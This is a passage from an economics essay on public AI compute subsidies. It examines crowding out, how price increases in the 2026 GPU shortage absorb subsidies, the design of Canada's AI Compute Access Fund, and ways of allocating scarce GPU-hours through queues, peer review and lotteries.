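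A broad tax subsidy can also fail. More than 14 countries and most American states give tax credits to "angel" investors, people who put their own money into young firms. Howell and colleagues found that the American credits increased angel investments by about 18%, but apparently created no additional high-tech firms or jobs. Many of the investments would have happened anyway. Company insiders and entrepreneurs' relatives often put money in informally, and the credit gave them a reason to call it angel investment. A modest tax saving had little influence on professional investors hoping for an enormous success. Compute subsidies may likewise have little influence on some heavily funded AI start-ups, for which compute is expensive but the possible reward is far larger.

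### Do large firms just take the money?

Criscuolo, Martin and colleagues (2019), in *Some Causal Effects of an Industrial Policy*, observed how large companies behave, which the British tax study had to assume. They studied a different kind of subsidy, British grants that paid for part of a firm's investment in buildings and equipment in poorer areas. European rules determined which areas qualified and how generous the grants could be. When the rules changed in 2000, some areas gained or lost support for reasons unrelated to their own prospects.

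Raising the maximum subsidy by ten percentage points increased manufacturing employment by 10%. The whole effect came from small firms, while large companies accepted the grants without increasing their activity.

Applicants were supposed to show that their project would not go ahead without the grant. *The Causal Effects of an Industrial Policy* (2012), the working paper behind the article, explains why this rule had little force. An official can't observe what a firm would have done without the grant, and a company with several plants can expand the subsidised one while it shrinks another. A large AI developer could do the same more easily, by running the approved project on subsidised GPUs and moving the GPUs it had planned to use there to other work.

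Evidence from China also suggests that subsidies to established firms may not add much. The government's "Made in China 2025" plan, announced in 2015, targeted ten industries, including information technology. Branstetter and Li (2022), in *Does "Made in China 2025" Work for China?*, compared listed manufacturers that mentioned the plan in their annual reports with those that didn't, before and after the first mention. Firms that mentioned it seem to have received more innovation subsidies, but the study found little statistical evidence that they increased their research spending or patents. It followed them for four years at most, so it could have missed slower effects. Some of the subsidies may also have been spent on things other than research, as Boeing and Peters found with earlier Chinese grants.

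Whether a subsidy displaces private spending probably depends more on a firm's access to money than on its size. A manufacturer with 40 employees may have no lender willing to finance an experiment, while an AI start-up of the same size may have $200 million of venture capital and a large cloud contract. A compute scheme that reserves help for small firms would treat the two alike, although the start-up has far more private spending for a subsidy to replace. To keep crowding out low, a funder would need to look at an applicant's cash and existing compute contracts as well as its headcount.

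### Vouchers by lottery

Innovation vouchers resemble cloud credits more closely than tax relief does. They give a small firm a fixed sum to spend on a service from approved suppliers. A Dutch scheme and a British one both chose recipients at random, which makes their results easier to interpret.

 The winners and losers should therefore have been alike at the start.

In 2004 the Dutch government offered small and medium-sized firms 100 vouchers, worth €7,500 each, for research by universities and other public institutes. Firms didn't have to submit a project proposal, and 1,044 applied on the first day. Cornet, Vroomen and van der Steeg interviewed 313 of them for *Do innovation vouchers help SMEs to cross the bridge towards science?* (2006). Of the 71 winners interviewed, 62 had commissioned research during the voucher period, compared with 20 of the 242 losers. So out of every ten vouchers,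 about eight paid for research that firms wouldn't otherwise have commissioned in that period, one paid for research the firm would have commissioned anyway, and one went unused.

If every project cost the same, this implies a ratio of about 0.9 for each euro the government actually spent. The vouchers displaced little private spending, but they didn't attract much either. About three-quarters of the winners' projects cost the firm nothing. More than half of the firms interviewed had never commissioned research from a public institute, so most had no such spending to cut.

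The British trial, Creative Credits, gave small and medium-sized firms around Manchester £4,000 towards design, software or other creative services, and required them to add at least £1,000. The organisers gave credits to 150 firms at random and used 301 others as controls, according to What Works Growth, a British centre that reviews evidence on local economic policy. *Creative Credits* (Bakhshi, Edwards and colleagues, 2013) found that about 96% of the winners went ahead with their project, compared with 12% of the controls. If every project cost £5,000, the ratio is about 1.1. The firms' contribution accounts for most of the difference from the Dutch figure.

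Extra spending didn't clearly lead to lasting results. Six months after the projects ended, 72.4% of winners had recently introduced a new product or service, compared with 55.9% of controls. At twelve months the figures were 70.8% and 63.0%, and the gap was no longer statistically significant. It narrowed mostly because the controls' rate rose. The sample was small enough that the true gap could have been anywhere from slightly negative to about 19 percentage points, so the benefit may have lasted. But winners were no more likely than controls to work with creative firms in the longer term.

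The effect of the Dutch scheme also seemed to fade at first. In a follow-up survey, Cornet, van der Steeg and Vroomen (2007) found that winners didn't work with public institutes more often over the next year and a half, though half of the 2004 winners didn't respond. Roelandt and van der Wiel (2020), in *The long-term impact of Dutch innovation vouchers*, used official business records, which avoid the problem of missing survey responses. Twelve years after the lottery, winners spent 12% more hours on research and employed 12% more people than losers. These are surprisingly large effects for €7,500, and both economists worked with the ministry responsible for the scheme. Both follow-ups could be right if firms stopped hiring universities and did more research themselves.

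### From research grants to GPU-hours

Cloud credits can pay for compute that the recipient already buys. If a start-up spends $20,000 a month on GPUs and receives $100,000 of credits, it can run the same jobs for five months and keep the cash. In that case, the credits add no compute, although the savings may help the company survive or hire an engineer.

Most academics in the survey cited by Allen and Taufer had no budget for cloud computing. An award to one of them can hardly displace cloud spending, though it might displace time on a campus machine, which another group could then use. The Dutch voucher result probably applies best to these researchers, and Wallsten's result to well-financed companies.

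Suppose a recipient planned to buy *B* hours, then receives an award of *G* hours that it can't resell and uses all of it. If *G* is larger than *B*, total use rises by at least *G* − *B*, so the ratio for compute is at least 1 − *B*/*G*. A company that planned to buy 50,000 hours could use an award of 10,000 to replace some of those purchases, without running any extra jobs. This is a reason to make awards large compared with what the recipient would otherwise have bought, if it has worthwhile uses for the hours.

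A reimbursement displaces private spending unless a firm's total spending rises by at least the amount the government pays. At Canada's two-thirds rate for domestic clouds, a firm that would have spent $300,000 anyway has to spend $900,000 before the extra $600,000 matches the government's payment. If it spends less than that, its own contribution falls below $300,000 and the ratio of extra spending to subsidy is below one. At India's 40% rate, spending has to rise by only two-thirds. A firm that couldn't have rented any GPUs without help has no private spending to displace, so all of its compute is additional at either rate.

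A higher subsidy rate helps more firms that couldn't otherwise afford their share of the cost, but it also wastes more money on firms that would have paid anyway. Funders can reduce this tradeoff by offering different rates to different applicants, but they then have to judge which applicants are short of money, and a flat rate was meant to avoid that screening.

Compute funders are well placed to measure displacement directly, because many already rank applicants and computing leaves better records than most research. A funder could collect two years of cloud bills and GPU-hours from applicants just above and just below its cut-off, then compare the totals. Howell's method would work here, and the outcome would be more direct than patents or venture capital. The funder would also need to ask rejected applicants for their records, perhaps in return for a small payment.

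### Would other donors give less?

A public compute programme could reduce spending by others as well as by its recipients. Companies might donate fewer credits, universities might postpone buying GPUs, or charities might move their grants elsewhere.

Suppose a public programme gives a laboratory 10,000 GPU-hours. In response, a company that donates compute to the laboratory gives 3,000 fewer hours, and a charity moves 2,000 hours' worth of support to another laboratory. The first laboratory gains only 5,000 hours, but the field gains 7,000, because the charity's money still pays for research. An evaluator who checked only the first laboratory's own spending would find no displacement.

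There is some evidence that private funders respond to changes in public funding. Howell's overview describes a study of researchers at 22 American universities whose federal funding fell, which found that part of their work moved to private funders. Companies may also spend less when public funding returns, although the study didn't test this.

It also found that the source of the money affected the results. Researchers who lost federal funding published less, and their chance of founding a high-tech start-up nearly halved, while their chance of appearing as an inventor on a patent doubled. Federal grants typically let researchers keep their results, whereas companies often claim them by contract. Public compute could therefore be worthwhile even if every hour of it replaced an hour donated by a company. A safety researcher who depends on a developer for next year's compute may hesitate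 to publish an embarrassing result about its model, and a public award would remove that pressure.

However, public GPU-hours can't easily replace free access to a company's own model, since only the company can provide it. A government's purchase of a supercomputer would give a developer little reason to stop offering researchers API credits, unless their work could use an open model instead.

Public support can also attract other donors. ITIF, an American think tank that argues for more public research spending, reports that most studies find an extra 10 to 30 cents of research for every dollar of government funding for university or government laboratories (ITIF, 2020). It also cites an OECD study in which each dollar given to firms produced $1.70 of research. National totals can mislead in the same way as comparisons of winners and losers, because governments and companies may both spend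 more when a field looks promising. The Dutch lottery provides a small direct example. Some technical universities offered to double the value of a firm's voucher, and three of the winners interviewed used the offer to commission €15,000 of research.

Compute awards that cover only machine time, such as those in UKRI's large 2026 call, leave other costs, such as staff, for others to fund. A charity could make the machine time more useful by paying for a researcher or an engineer. If the charity had previously paid for GPUs, this switch would count as displacement when looking only at compute spending, but the project might gain more from the engineer.

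Public compute probably displaces the most university spending when universities can depend on it. A three-month award gives a university little reason to cancel a cluster that would last for years, but a permanent allocation for every researcher would give it much more reason to spend the money on something else. The richest universities could withdraw the most spending because they already buy the most GPUs.

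## Who captures the subsidy, and what does it distort?

Even if a subsidy displaces no private spending, its recipients may gain little, because suppliers can raise their prices. Buyers' and sellers' shares of the benefit depend on how easily each side can change the amount it buys or sells.

### Splitting 30 cents

Suppose an H100 rents for $2.74 an hour and a government pays 30 cents toward every GPU-hour that anyone buys. At that rent, customers will want more hours, but providers have no reason to supply them. Rents therefore rise until supply matches demand.

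How much rents rise depends on two elasticities. Supply elasticity, *S*, is the percentage by which providers increase the hours they offer when rents rise by 1%. Demand elasticity, *D*, is the percentage by which customers cut back when the price they pay rises by 1%. Buyers keep *S*/(*S* + *D*) of a small subsidy, and sellers get the rest.

If *S* is 0.5 and *D* is 1, rents rise by 20 cents, or 7.3%, to $2.94, so providers offer about 3.6% more hours. Customers pay $2.64 after the discount, about 3.6% less than before, so they want about 3.6% more hours, which matches the added supply. Buyers keep a third of the subsidy and sellers two-thirds. If providers couldn't add any hours, sellers would get the whole 30 cents. If *S* were 3, buyers would keep three-quarters of it. As long as providers compete, the split is the same whether the government pays them or their customers.

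These shares apply when a subsidy covers the whole market, as a very large voucher scheme might. A small scheme has almost no effect on rents. If only 5 million of the 100 million GPU-hours that customers use qualify for the 30-cent discount, rents rise by about one cent and recipients keep the other 29.

But everyone else pays the extra cent too. The government spends $1.5 million, and sellers collect an extra $1 million across all 100 million hours, which is still two-thirds of the subsidy. Buyers outside the scheme pay about $950,000 of that. A charity may not mind if those buyers are mostly large AI companies, but it should mind more if many are laboratories that its reviewers turned down.

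### How tight was the GPU market in 2026?

Providers probably couldn't expand quickly for much of 2026. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the price of one-year H100 rental contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. By then on-demand GPUs of every type had sold out, and customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

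High rents would normally lead operators to add machines, but memory chips had become so expensive that server makers raised their prices sharply, and some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters. The research firm TrendForce expects memory to stay scarce through 2027, according to The New Indian Express's *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs*.

The shortage was worst for newer chips. Asianet Newsable reported that between January and October, rents rose 160% for Nvidia's H200 and 120% for its B200. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) groups advertised prices by the age of the chip. The median hourly price for the newest group rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while the median for the group that includes the H100 rose only from $1.35 to $1.60 and the oldest chips became cheaper. These comparisons are rough because the mix of listings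 changes monthly. Still, a voucher for small experiments on old chips probably loses less of its value to higher rents than one for the latest hardware.

Rising rents show that demand outgrew supply, but not how large *S* is. Supply responds more over years than over months, because data centres take time to build. Contract rents for some of the newest chips had already started to fall in November. Where GPUs sit idle, as in India's scheme and some Chinese cities, extra demand can bring them into use without much effect on price.

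When compute is very scarce, a voucher may not buy anything. SemiAnalysis explains that providers seldom change their on-demand prices, so a surge in demand first causes a shortage of machines. Large AI companies sign contracts for four or five years and have been renewing their old H100 clusters, which keeps those chips away from smaller customers. A laboratory with a voucher but no contract would have to wait, or take a machine that another small customer wanted.

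The alternative is to subsidise supply. Romer (2001) posed the same choice for research staff in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*. A new public machine should lower rental prices, because its users no longer need to rent elsewhere. But if Nvidia's order book is full, a government that buys 10,000 GPUs may get chips that would otherwise have gone to a cloud provider. Total supply then grows only once manufacturers can make more chips.

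### When research money became higher pay

The best-known precedent comes from scientists' salaries. *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee 1998) used American survey data on pay to study the effects of increased government research spending. Most research spending goes on salaries, and the number of scientists can't grow quickly, so a significant part of the extra money raised the pay of people already in the field, especially physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work was closely tied to defence. Civil and mining engineers, who did little defence work, saw no such rise, according to *rerouting the pork barrel*, a commentary on the study.

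Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of how well research subsidies work may be 30% to 50% too high. The subsidies also raised scientists' pay at firms that received no government money, which left those firms less to spend on research.

An evaluator of compute subsidies could make a similar mistake. If a firm's spending on GPUs rises by 20%, from $1 million to $1.2 million, while rental prices rise by 10%, the firm gets only about 9% more GPU-hours. Funders can avoid the problem by counting GPU-hours and adjusting for differences between chips.

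The supply of chips can grow faster than the supply of scientists, because a factory can expand within a few years, whereas a physicist takes a decade or more to train. A closer parallel may be subsidies for buying equipment. Goolsbee (1998) found in *Investment Subsidies and Wages in Capital Goods Industries* that much of the benefit went to the equipment's makers and their workers. For GPUs, the beneficiaries would include Nvidia and the memory companies as well as the cloud provider that bills for the compute.

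### Could a subsidy make AI models dearer?

The elasticity formula assumes that no single seller can set the price. The owner of an AI model often can, and can also change how easy the model is to use. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines how this could affect an access subsidy that pays part of the cost each time a customer uses a model.

In their model, a developer sells access to a firm that adapts the technology for its own product. The developer chooses a high or low fee and how open to be, meaning how much information, tooling and freedom it gives the customer. Openness makes the customer's work cheaper, but some of that help would also make it easier to adopt a rival's model, which arrives in the second period at the low fee. But a customer that uses the developer's model a lot gets better at using it, and loses some of that advantage by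 switching.

When this learning is strong enough, the developer charges the low fee at first so that the customer gains experience and stays. A subsidy increases the customer's use of the model, so a high fee brings in more money. The developer may then switch to the high fee and restrict openness to keep the customer from leaving.

In the paper's numerical example, a subsidy of 0.5 per use can lead the developer to raise its fee from 0.8 to 2.5. The customer then pays 2.0 after the subsidy, two and a half times the original fee. Near the middle of the range where this happens, the model's equations imply that use of the product falls by about 39% in the first period and 5% in the second.

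With the same numbers, however, the harmful switch occurs over only about 3% of the learning strengths for which the model is valid. Over another 6%, where learning is weaker, the subsidy makes the developer open its model fully and let the customer leave. Both developers, the customer and consumers then all gain, before counting the subsidy's cost to the government. Over the rest of the valid range, the fee stays the same and the customer keeps the whole subsidy.

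These sudden jumps come from the assumption that the developer has only two fees to choose from. If it could set any fee and cared only about its current revenue, it would raise the fee by half the subsidy. The analysis also assumes that the developer has no rival in the first period, that the competing models are equally capable, and that the customer ignores the future when deciding how much to invest in adapting them. Several companies now sell broadly similar models, so a developer that tripled its fee would probably lose customers at once. The danger seems greatest for a specialised model with no close substitute.

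### When do consumers gain more than the government spends?

Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, reach a more favourable result for subsidies on the compute itself. In their model, one provider sells fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on specialised data) to two competing firms, such as makers of AI legal assistants. Each firm prepares its own data, pays the provider to train on it, then sets a price for its product. More data makes a better product, but the costs of preparing it and training on it both rise with the square of the amount.

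The government pays a share of the provider's training costs. The provider charges less for fine-tuning, the firms train on more data, and consumers get better products. Consumers always gain in this model, but their gain exceeds the government's spending only when *c*<sub>F</sub> + 2*c*<sub>V</sub> is below a threshold, where *c*<sub>F</sub> measures the cost of compute and *c*<sub>V</sub> the cost of preparing data. If either is high, firms add too little data to justify the expense. The subsidy rate also matters, because a very high rate pays for a lot of training that is worth less than it costs.

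In a simplified version where the two firms don't compete, the threshold is 1. If both cost measures are 0.3, the sum is 0.9, and a 10% subsidy gives consumers about $1.06 for each dollar the government spends. A 50% subsidy gives them 82 cents. If the compute measure doubles to 0.6, even a 10% subsidy gives them 80 cents.

So in this model, the case for subsidies is stronger when compute is cheap, although applicants have the most reason to ask for them when it is expensive. The rise in rents during 2026 would therefore have weakened the case. But the comparison counts only consumers' gains and leaves out company profits and knowledge that other people can reuse. It is therefore a reasonable test for a scheme like Beijing's, which offers 100 million yuan a year to firms that provide large-model services and covers up to 30% of their computing costs. But it undervalues safety research, whose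 main product is knowledge that the laboratory gives away. Qian and colleagues also assume that the subsidy doesn't itself make GPUs more expensive, which is doubtful for a large programme in a tight market.

### Too much compute and too few engineers

A subsidy for one input encourages recipients to use too much of it. This incentive is now particularly strong in Canada's AI Compute Access Fund. In November 2026 the government raised its share of compute costs from two-thirds to as much as 80% for firms that use Canadian-owned clouds, according to BetaKit's *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs under AI Compute Access*.

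Suppose a firm could pay an engineer $50,000 to make its software more efficient and save $100,000 of compute. Without a subsidy, it would gain $50,000. If the government covers 80% of compute costs, the firm would save only $20,000 on compute, so it keeps the inefficient software and the government pays $80,000 for unnecessary compute.

The fund's rules cover storage and some software licences but not salaries, and ISED's guide also excludes support plans. Yet about half of the AI researchers CSET surveyed said they would spend extra money on people first.

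In some fields, physical testing is scarcer than compute or programmers. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), argues that testing becomes the bottleneck as AI makes ideas almost free to generate. AI can predict millions of new crystal structures, but someone still has to make the materials and measure them. A promising drug molecule may need a decade of trials. Canada's latest call for proposals is for health and life sciences, according to *Ottawa's AI compute fund now favours Canadian-owned clouds* (Potter, 2026). Some firms in those fields may use cheap compute to lengthen a list of candidate drugs that they already can't afford to test.

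Restricting a subsidy to compute discourages misuse, but a funder could keep most of that benefit while letting recipients spend a fixed share of the award, perhaps a fifth, on engineers or data.

### What happens when the credits run out?

A start-up that builds its product on one cloud provider's free credits has to pay full price once the credits expire. By then its staff know the provider's tools, and its data is stored on the provider's machines. The provider can use the credits to win a customer, much as the developer in Xu and colleagues' model charges a low fee at first and recovers the money later.

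In that model, the customer stays if what it has learned about the developer's product is worth at least as much as the help it could take to a rival. The same comparison suggests dependence should be weaker for plain GPU rental, since a training job that runs on one provider's H100s usually runs on another's with modest changes. Dependence should be stronger for a product built around one company's model or its specialised cloud services. There is little direct evidence on how many recipients stay with a provider after their credits end, or what they pay.

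Funders sometimes add to the problem. Canada's guide excludes data transfer fees, so recipients get help with their bills if they stay with a provider but not with the cost of moving their data out. Applicants must also have a compute contract in place or under negotiation, so they have to approach a supplier before they know whether they will be funded. A funder could instead cover the cost of one move, or ask recipients to show early on that their work can run elsewhere. That test would not be worthwhile for a small project, and in a year like 2026 a start-up that was free to leave its provider might not have found GPUs elsewhere.

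### Staying small, or spending more, to qualify

Canada's fund is open only to firms with fewer than 500 full-time-equivalent employees and considers projects with up to $5 million of eligible compute costs. A firm with 499 employees could lose as much as $4 million of support by hiring one more before applying. Firms might bunch just below the limit, as households in Colombia did. But a company of that size probably spends tens of millions of dollars a year on pay, so few would stop growing for a one-off award. Some might use contractors instead of hiring employees.

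The lower limit is more likely to change behaviour. Projects with less than $100,000 of eligible costs don't qualify. A firm that needs $90,000 of compute would pay all of it, but if it raised its budget to $100,000 and won 80% support, it would pay only $20,000. The government would spend $80,000 to get $10,000 of extra computing, much of it probably useless. A simpler route for small requests would remove this incentive. At the upper limit, the rate could fall gradually as firms grow, so that no firm loses its whole award by hiring one more person.

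### Canada's preference for Canadian clouds

Canada's compute subsidies increasingly favour Canadian-controlled providers. Under the fund's original rules, a foreign company counted as domestic if it had a Canadian subsidiary and kept the computing and data in Canada, so a large American cloud company's data centre in Toronto could qualify for the two-thirds rate. The new 80% rate is for providers that Canadians own, operate and govern. Other eligible providers based in Canada get 50%, according to Faisal (2026), in *Canada Pours Another $700 Million Into AI Compute*.

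The gap gives Canadian-owned providers a lot of room to raise their prices. A customer pays half of a foreign-owned provider's bill but only a fifth of a Canadian-owned one's, so it pays the same even if the Canadian-owned provider charges two and a half times as much. Under the old rates, a provider that qualified as Canadian could charge one and a half times as much as one that didn't. If a foreign-owned provider rents out an H100 for $2.74, the customer and the government each pay $1.37. If a Canadian-owned provider charged $6.85, the customer would still pay $1.37, but the government would pay $5.48.

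Competition among Canadian-owned providers should keep prices well below that. The $5 million limit also helps, because a firm that pays more per hour gets fewer hours before it reaches the limit. But recipients have little reason to bargain, since they save only 20 cents for each dollar they negotiate off the bill.

The higher rate also spreads the money less widely. The government added $700 million to the fund in 2026, bringing it to $1 billion in Canadian dollars. That would help pay for $1.5 billion of compute at two-thirds support, compared with $1.25 billion at 80%. The fund already has too little money for its applicants. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, said it had received about 1,500 requests when officials had expected a couple of hundred. By late November 2026, it had committed $118 million to 89 companies.

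In May, Solomon described a "dual policy goal" of giving firms access to compute and making sure they use Canadian suppliers, according to BetaKit's *Feds announce $66 million for 44 businesses through AI Compute Access Fund*. The argument is that guaranteed customers will persuade Canadian providers to build more data centres. That would make supply more elastic and let later customers keep more of the benefit. If providers don't build, the government will have paid more for computing than other suppliers would have charged. Canada may reasonably pay something for independence from foreign suppliers, but the price would be easier to judge if the government reported it separately.

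Canada is also trying to increase supply directly. It has offered about $890 million over seven years to design, build and run a public system, according to ISED's *AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program*. In its 2026 budget, it promised Canadian companies access to another 500 megawatts of computing capacity. That would power roughly 240,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, by SemiAnalysis's conversion.

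Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary of the budget, explains that large technology companies have tied up much of the available capacity in long contracts. The government could commit to buying computing time from a new data centre and resell it to smaller firms, or guarantee part of the centre's financing. Solomon said in BetaKit's *Q&A* (2026) that officials hadn't chosen the exact method. Either would address the shortage more directly than a bigger discount for customers competing for the same machines, but taxpayers would bear a loss if demand fell.

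### Do public schemes enrich the technology giants?

One objection to compute subsidies is that the money goes to the companies that need it least. Five American technology companies own most of the world's AI compute, so vouchers that work on any cloud are likely to send them a lot of public money. A rule favouring small or domestic clouds would direct the money to other providers, but those providers mostly buy Nvidia's chips, so some of it would still go to Nvidia. The list price of one Nvidia workstation GPU rose from about $8,565 at its launch in March 2025 to $16,000 by August 2026, according to The New Indian Express.

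Revenue isn't the same as profit, however. A provider that receives $1 million of vouchers has to supply $1 million of computing, and in 2026 it could usually have sold the same hours to somebody else. It gains only if the extra demand raises its prices or fills machines that would have been idle. Canada's entire fund, which runs until 2030, is worth less than a tenth of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A programme of that size can hardly affect the world price of renting compute. Even if prices rise slightly and sellers gain a little on every hour, most of the cost falls on the biggest buyers, which are large AI companies themselves.

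The objection is stronger when a scheme limits recipients to a few suppliers or, like Canada's 80% rate, gives them less reason to bargain. It also applies to the future customers that suppliers can gain. For example, a company that donates compute to the American research programme introduces thousands of scientists to its systems at a modest cost.

Governments can use their size to get better terms, as India did by making suppliers bid against each other. A scheme that reimburses bills could set a maximum price per GPU-hour for each type of chip, based on what unsubsidised customers pay, and leave recipients to cover anything above it. Recipients would then keep all the savings from negotiating a higher price down to the maximum. The funder would also have a record of what its recipients paid, which it could compare with market rents to see how much of the subsidy was going to suppliers.

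## How should scarce GPU-hours be shared among eligible applicants?

Limiting prices stops suppliers from taking too much of a subsidy, but the funder still has to decide which applicants get the hours. Eligible applicants usually ask for more free compute than is available. Isambard-AI, Britain's most powerful public machine, has 5,448 GPUs, according to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. Running them all nonstop for a year would provide about 48 million GPU-hours. Sovereign AI, a government fund, received over 200 applications in three months for a total of more than 67 million GPU-hours, according to its *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026).

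Requests probably exaggerate need, because applicants lose nothing by asking for more hours. According to its *Offer Beyond Investment*, Sovereign AI also scores start-ups partly on whether they have a "material compute requirement", so a modest request may make an application look weaker. Still, there are signs of a real shortage. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) describes an official evaluation of Britain's AI Research Resource by the consultancy London Economics, which found that capacity met demand in the first phase, but that demand was starting to strain it by the end of the evaluation, particularly because of Sovereign AI's awards.

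The size of the shortage is harder to establish. Salmon also describes a study by another consultancy, Technopolis, which puts current British demand at 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year and estimates that national facilities meet about 15% of it. The 15% can't be a share of those hours, because 15% of 33 billion is about 5 billion, a hundred times what Isambard-AI could produce in a year. It may be the share of survey respondents who used national machines.

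### First come, first served

The simplest rule is to serve people in the order they apply. The European Union does this for smaller requests at its AI Factories, which are centres built around public supercomputers. Firms new to supercomputers can get "Playground" access without competing for it, provided they pass a check of eligibility and technical fit. EuroHPC JU, the body that runs the EU's shared supercomputers, says in *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025) that these firms can start within two working days. More experienced firms can get up to 50,000 GPU-hours for three months, with approval within four working days, according to EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*.

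Allocating hours in order of application costs very little to run, and a start-up with engineers waiting may value a quick answer more than a larger award. It works well when there are enough hours for everyone, but otherwise it rewards applicants who hear about the offer early and have someone free to fill in the form. The Dutch voucher scheme drew ten applications per voucher on its first day, so awarding vouchers in order of arrival would have favored the firms that applied fastest.

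Applicants can game the rule by applying before they have a project, because a weak application submitted early takes priority over a strong one submitted later. A funder can discourage this by cancelling awards that recipients don't start using promptly, as India does after 30 days.

A short deadline can have a similar effect even when reviewers score the applications. Britain's *Cloud access call* was open from 17 to 24 July 2026, so a firm whose technical director was on holiday that week may have missed it.

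Under the EU's rules for scientists, experts assess proposals after cut-off dates about two months apart, and successful proposals get compute in order of arrival, according to EuroHPC JU (2025). This keeps out poor proposals, but among acceptable ones it still favours those who apply earlier. Britain uses a lottery to allocate compute.

### How well can reviewers tell proposals apart?

Expert review is meant to give GPU-hours to the projects that will use them best. It depends on experts being able to recognise those projects in advance, but they often disagree about which ones to choose.

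The largest test of reviewer agreement in AI research took place in 2021, when the NeurIPS conference sent a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) found in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* that the committees disagreed on 23% of those papers. Because both committees rejected most papers, that level of disagreement means about half of the accepted list would have changed if the conference had run its review again.

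Grant reviewers can disagree even more. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018), 43 reviewers assessed 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health. Different reviewers' ratings of the same application were no more similar than ratings of different applications. But all 25 applications had eventually won funding, so they were fairly similar in quality.

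Reviewers' scores predict results better across a wider range of scores. Li and Agha examined more than 130,000 funded grants from the same agency in *Big Names or Big Ideas* (2015). A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, even after they allowed for the applicant's record. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalyzed the best-scoring grants in this data and found that scores did little to identify the most productive ones. None of these studies concerns compute awards, but together they suggest that reviewers can weed out poor proposals much more reliably than they can rank good ones.

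Averaging scores from more reviewers gives a more reliable measure of an application's quality. Suppose that only 20% of the variation in a single reviewer's scores reflects real differences in quality, and the rest is noise. If *n* reviewers make independent errors, the share that reflects quality in their average score is 0.2*n*/(1 + 0.2(*n* − 1)), or 33% for two reviewers and 56% for five. This gain is worth the extra reviewing for an award of a million GPU-hours, but probably not for one of 10,000.

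Applicants can also improve their chances without improving their projects, most simply by adding a famous name. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, sent reviewers the same finance paper under different names. Of the reviewers, 65% recommended rejection when the only named author was little known, compared with 23% when the only named author was a Nobel laureate. Writing well also helps, and it now takes less effort. UKRI lets applicants for its small awards use generative AI to prepare their forms, which helps people who write poor English but also makes it easy to submit many plausible proposals.

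The *Journal of Political Economy* will raise its submission fee to as much as $500 in 2027 to discourage poor AI-assisted papers, according to Hindustan Times' *AI is swallowing maths. Is economics next?*. A similar fee for compute applications would deter casual requests, but it would be hardest on applicants with little money, whom subsidies are often meant to help.

### Applicants who judge one another

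Britain's *AI open access call* instead required every applicant to review up to five other proposals, and UKRI automatically rejected the proposal of anyone who missed the review deadline. The call offered 8 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, about a sixth of the machine's yearly output. Each project could request between 50,000 and 1.4 million hours, so there was room for 160 of the smallest projects or only five of the largest.

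If 100 applicants each wrote five reviews, at three hours per review, they would spend 1,500 hours, worth $75,000 at $50 an hour. That is about 0.3% of the value of the compute, which was about $22 million at the October 2026 H100 rate. The same process would suit small awards badly. If one in five applicants for 10,000 GPU-hours succeeded, each $27,400 award would require $3,750 worth of reviewers' time.

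Astronomers have tested this kind of review for telescope time, which, like compute, is scarce, expensive and impossible to store. *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning* (Kerzendorf, Patat and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment at the European Southern Observatory in which applicants' reviews were statistically similar to those of a traditional panel. This shows that applicants can replace experts, but not that either group is accurate, since panels themselves often disagree.

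Applicants who review each other's proposals may mark down their rivals. *Peer review and competition in the Art Exhibition Game* (Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing, 2016) reports this behavior in a laboratory experiment where people made pictures and judged each other's. When participants competed for the same prizes, they reviewed more selfishly and agreed less in their judgments.

UKRI divided applicants into separate pools so that they would not review their direct competitors. Suppose pools A and B review each other's proposals, and each has its own 4 million GPU-hours. A reviewer from pool A gains nothing by scoring a pool B proposal harshly, because that can help only other applicants in pool B. If the pools shared one budget, the reviewer would have a reason to mark down every proposal from pool B.

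With separate budgets, though, if pool A happens to contain most of the best proposals, some of them will lose while weaker ones in pool B win. Assigning proposals randomly to large pools would make this less likely. The pools also can't stop a company from giving a commercial competitor a bad score out of general hostility, or from learning its plans by reading its proposal. And some applicants will do the minimum on their required reviews, because the care they take doesn't affect how their own proposal is ranked.

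### Drawing lots among good applications

After review, UKRI sorts proposals for the open access call into three tiers. Proposals in the top tier get hours first, those in the middle tier get what is left, and those in the bottom tier get none. If there aren't enough hours for every proposal in a tier, UKRI can use partial randomisation to choose among them.

Suppose the top tier asks for 5 million of the 8 million hours and the middle tier asks for 9 million. Everyone in the top tier gets the hours they requested, and a draw awards the remaining 3 million to about a third of the middle tier. If the top tier asks for 12 million instead, about two-thirds of its requests succeed and the middle tier gets nothing. An excellent proposal can lose to a slightly worse one in the same tier, but if reviewers can't reliably tell them apart, they would make many of the same mistakes with a strict ranking.

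In theory, a lottery saves applicants work, because once a proposal is clearly good enough to enter the draw, polishing it further doesn't improve its chances. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery for some exploratory grants since 2013, but most of the applicants surveyed in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy et al., 2020) said it had not changed how long they spent on their applications. This makes sense, since they still had to get past the reviewers and couldn't be sure where the line was.

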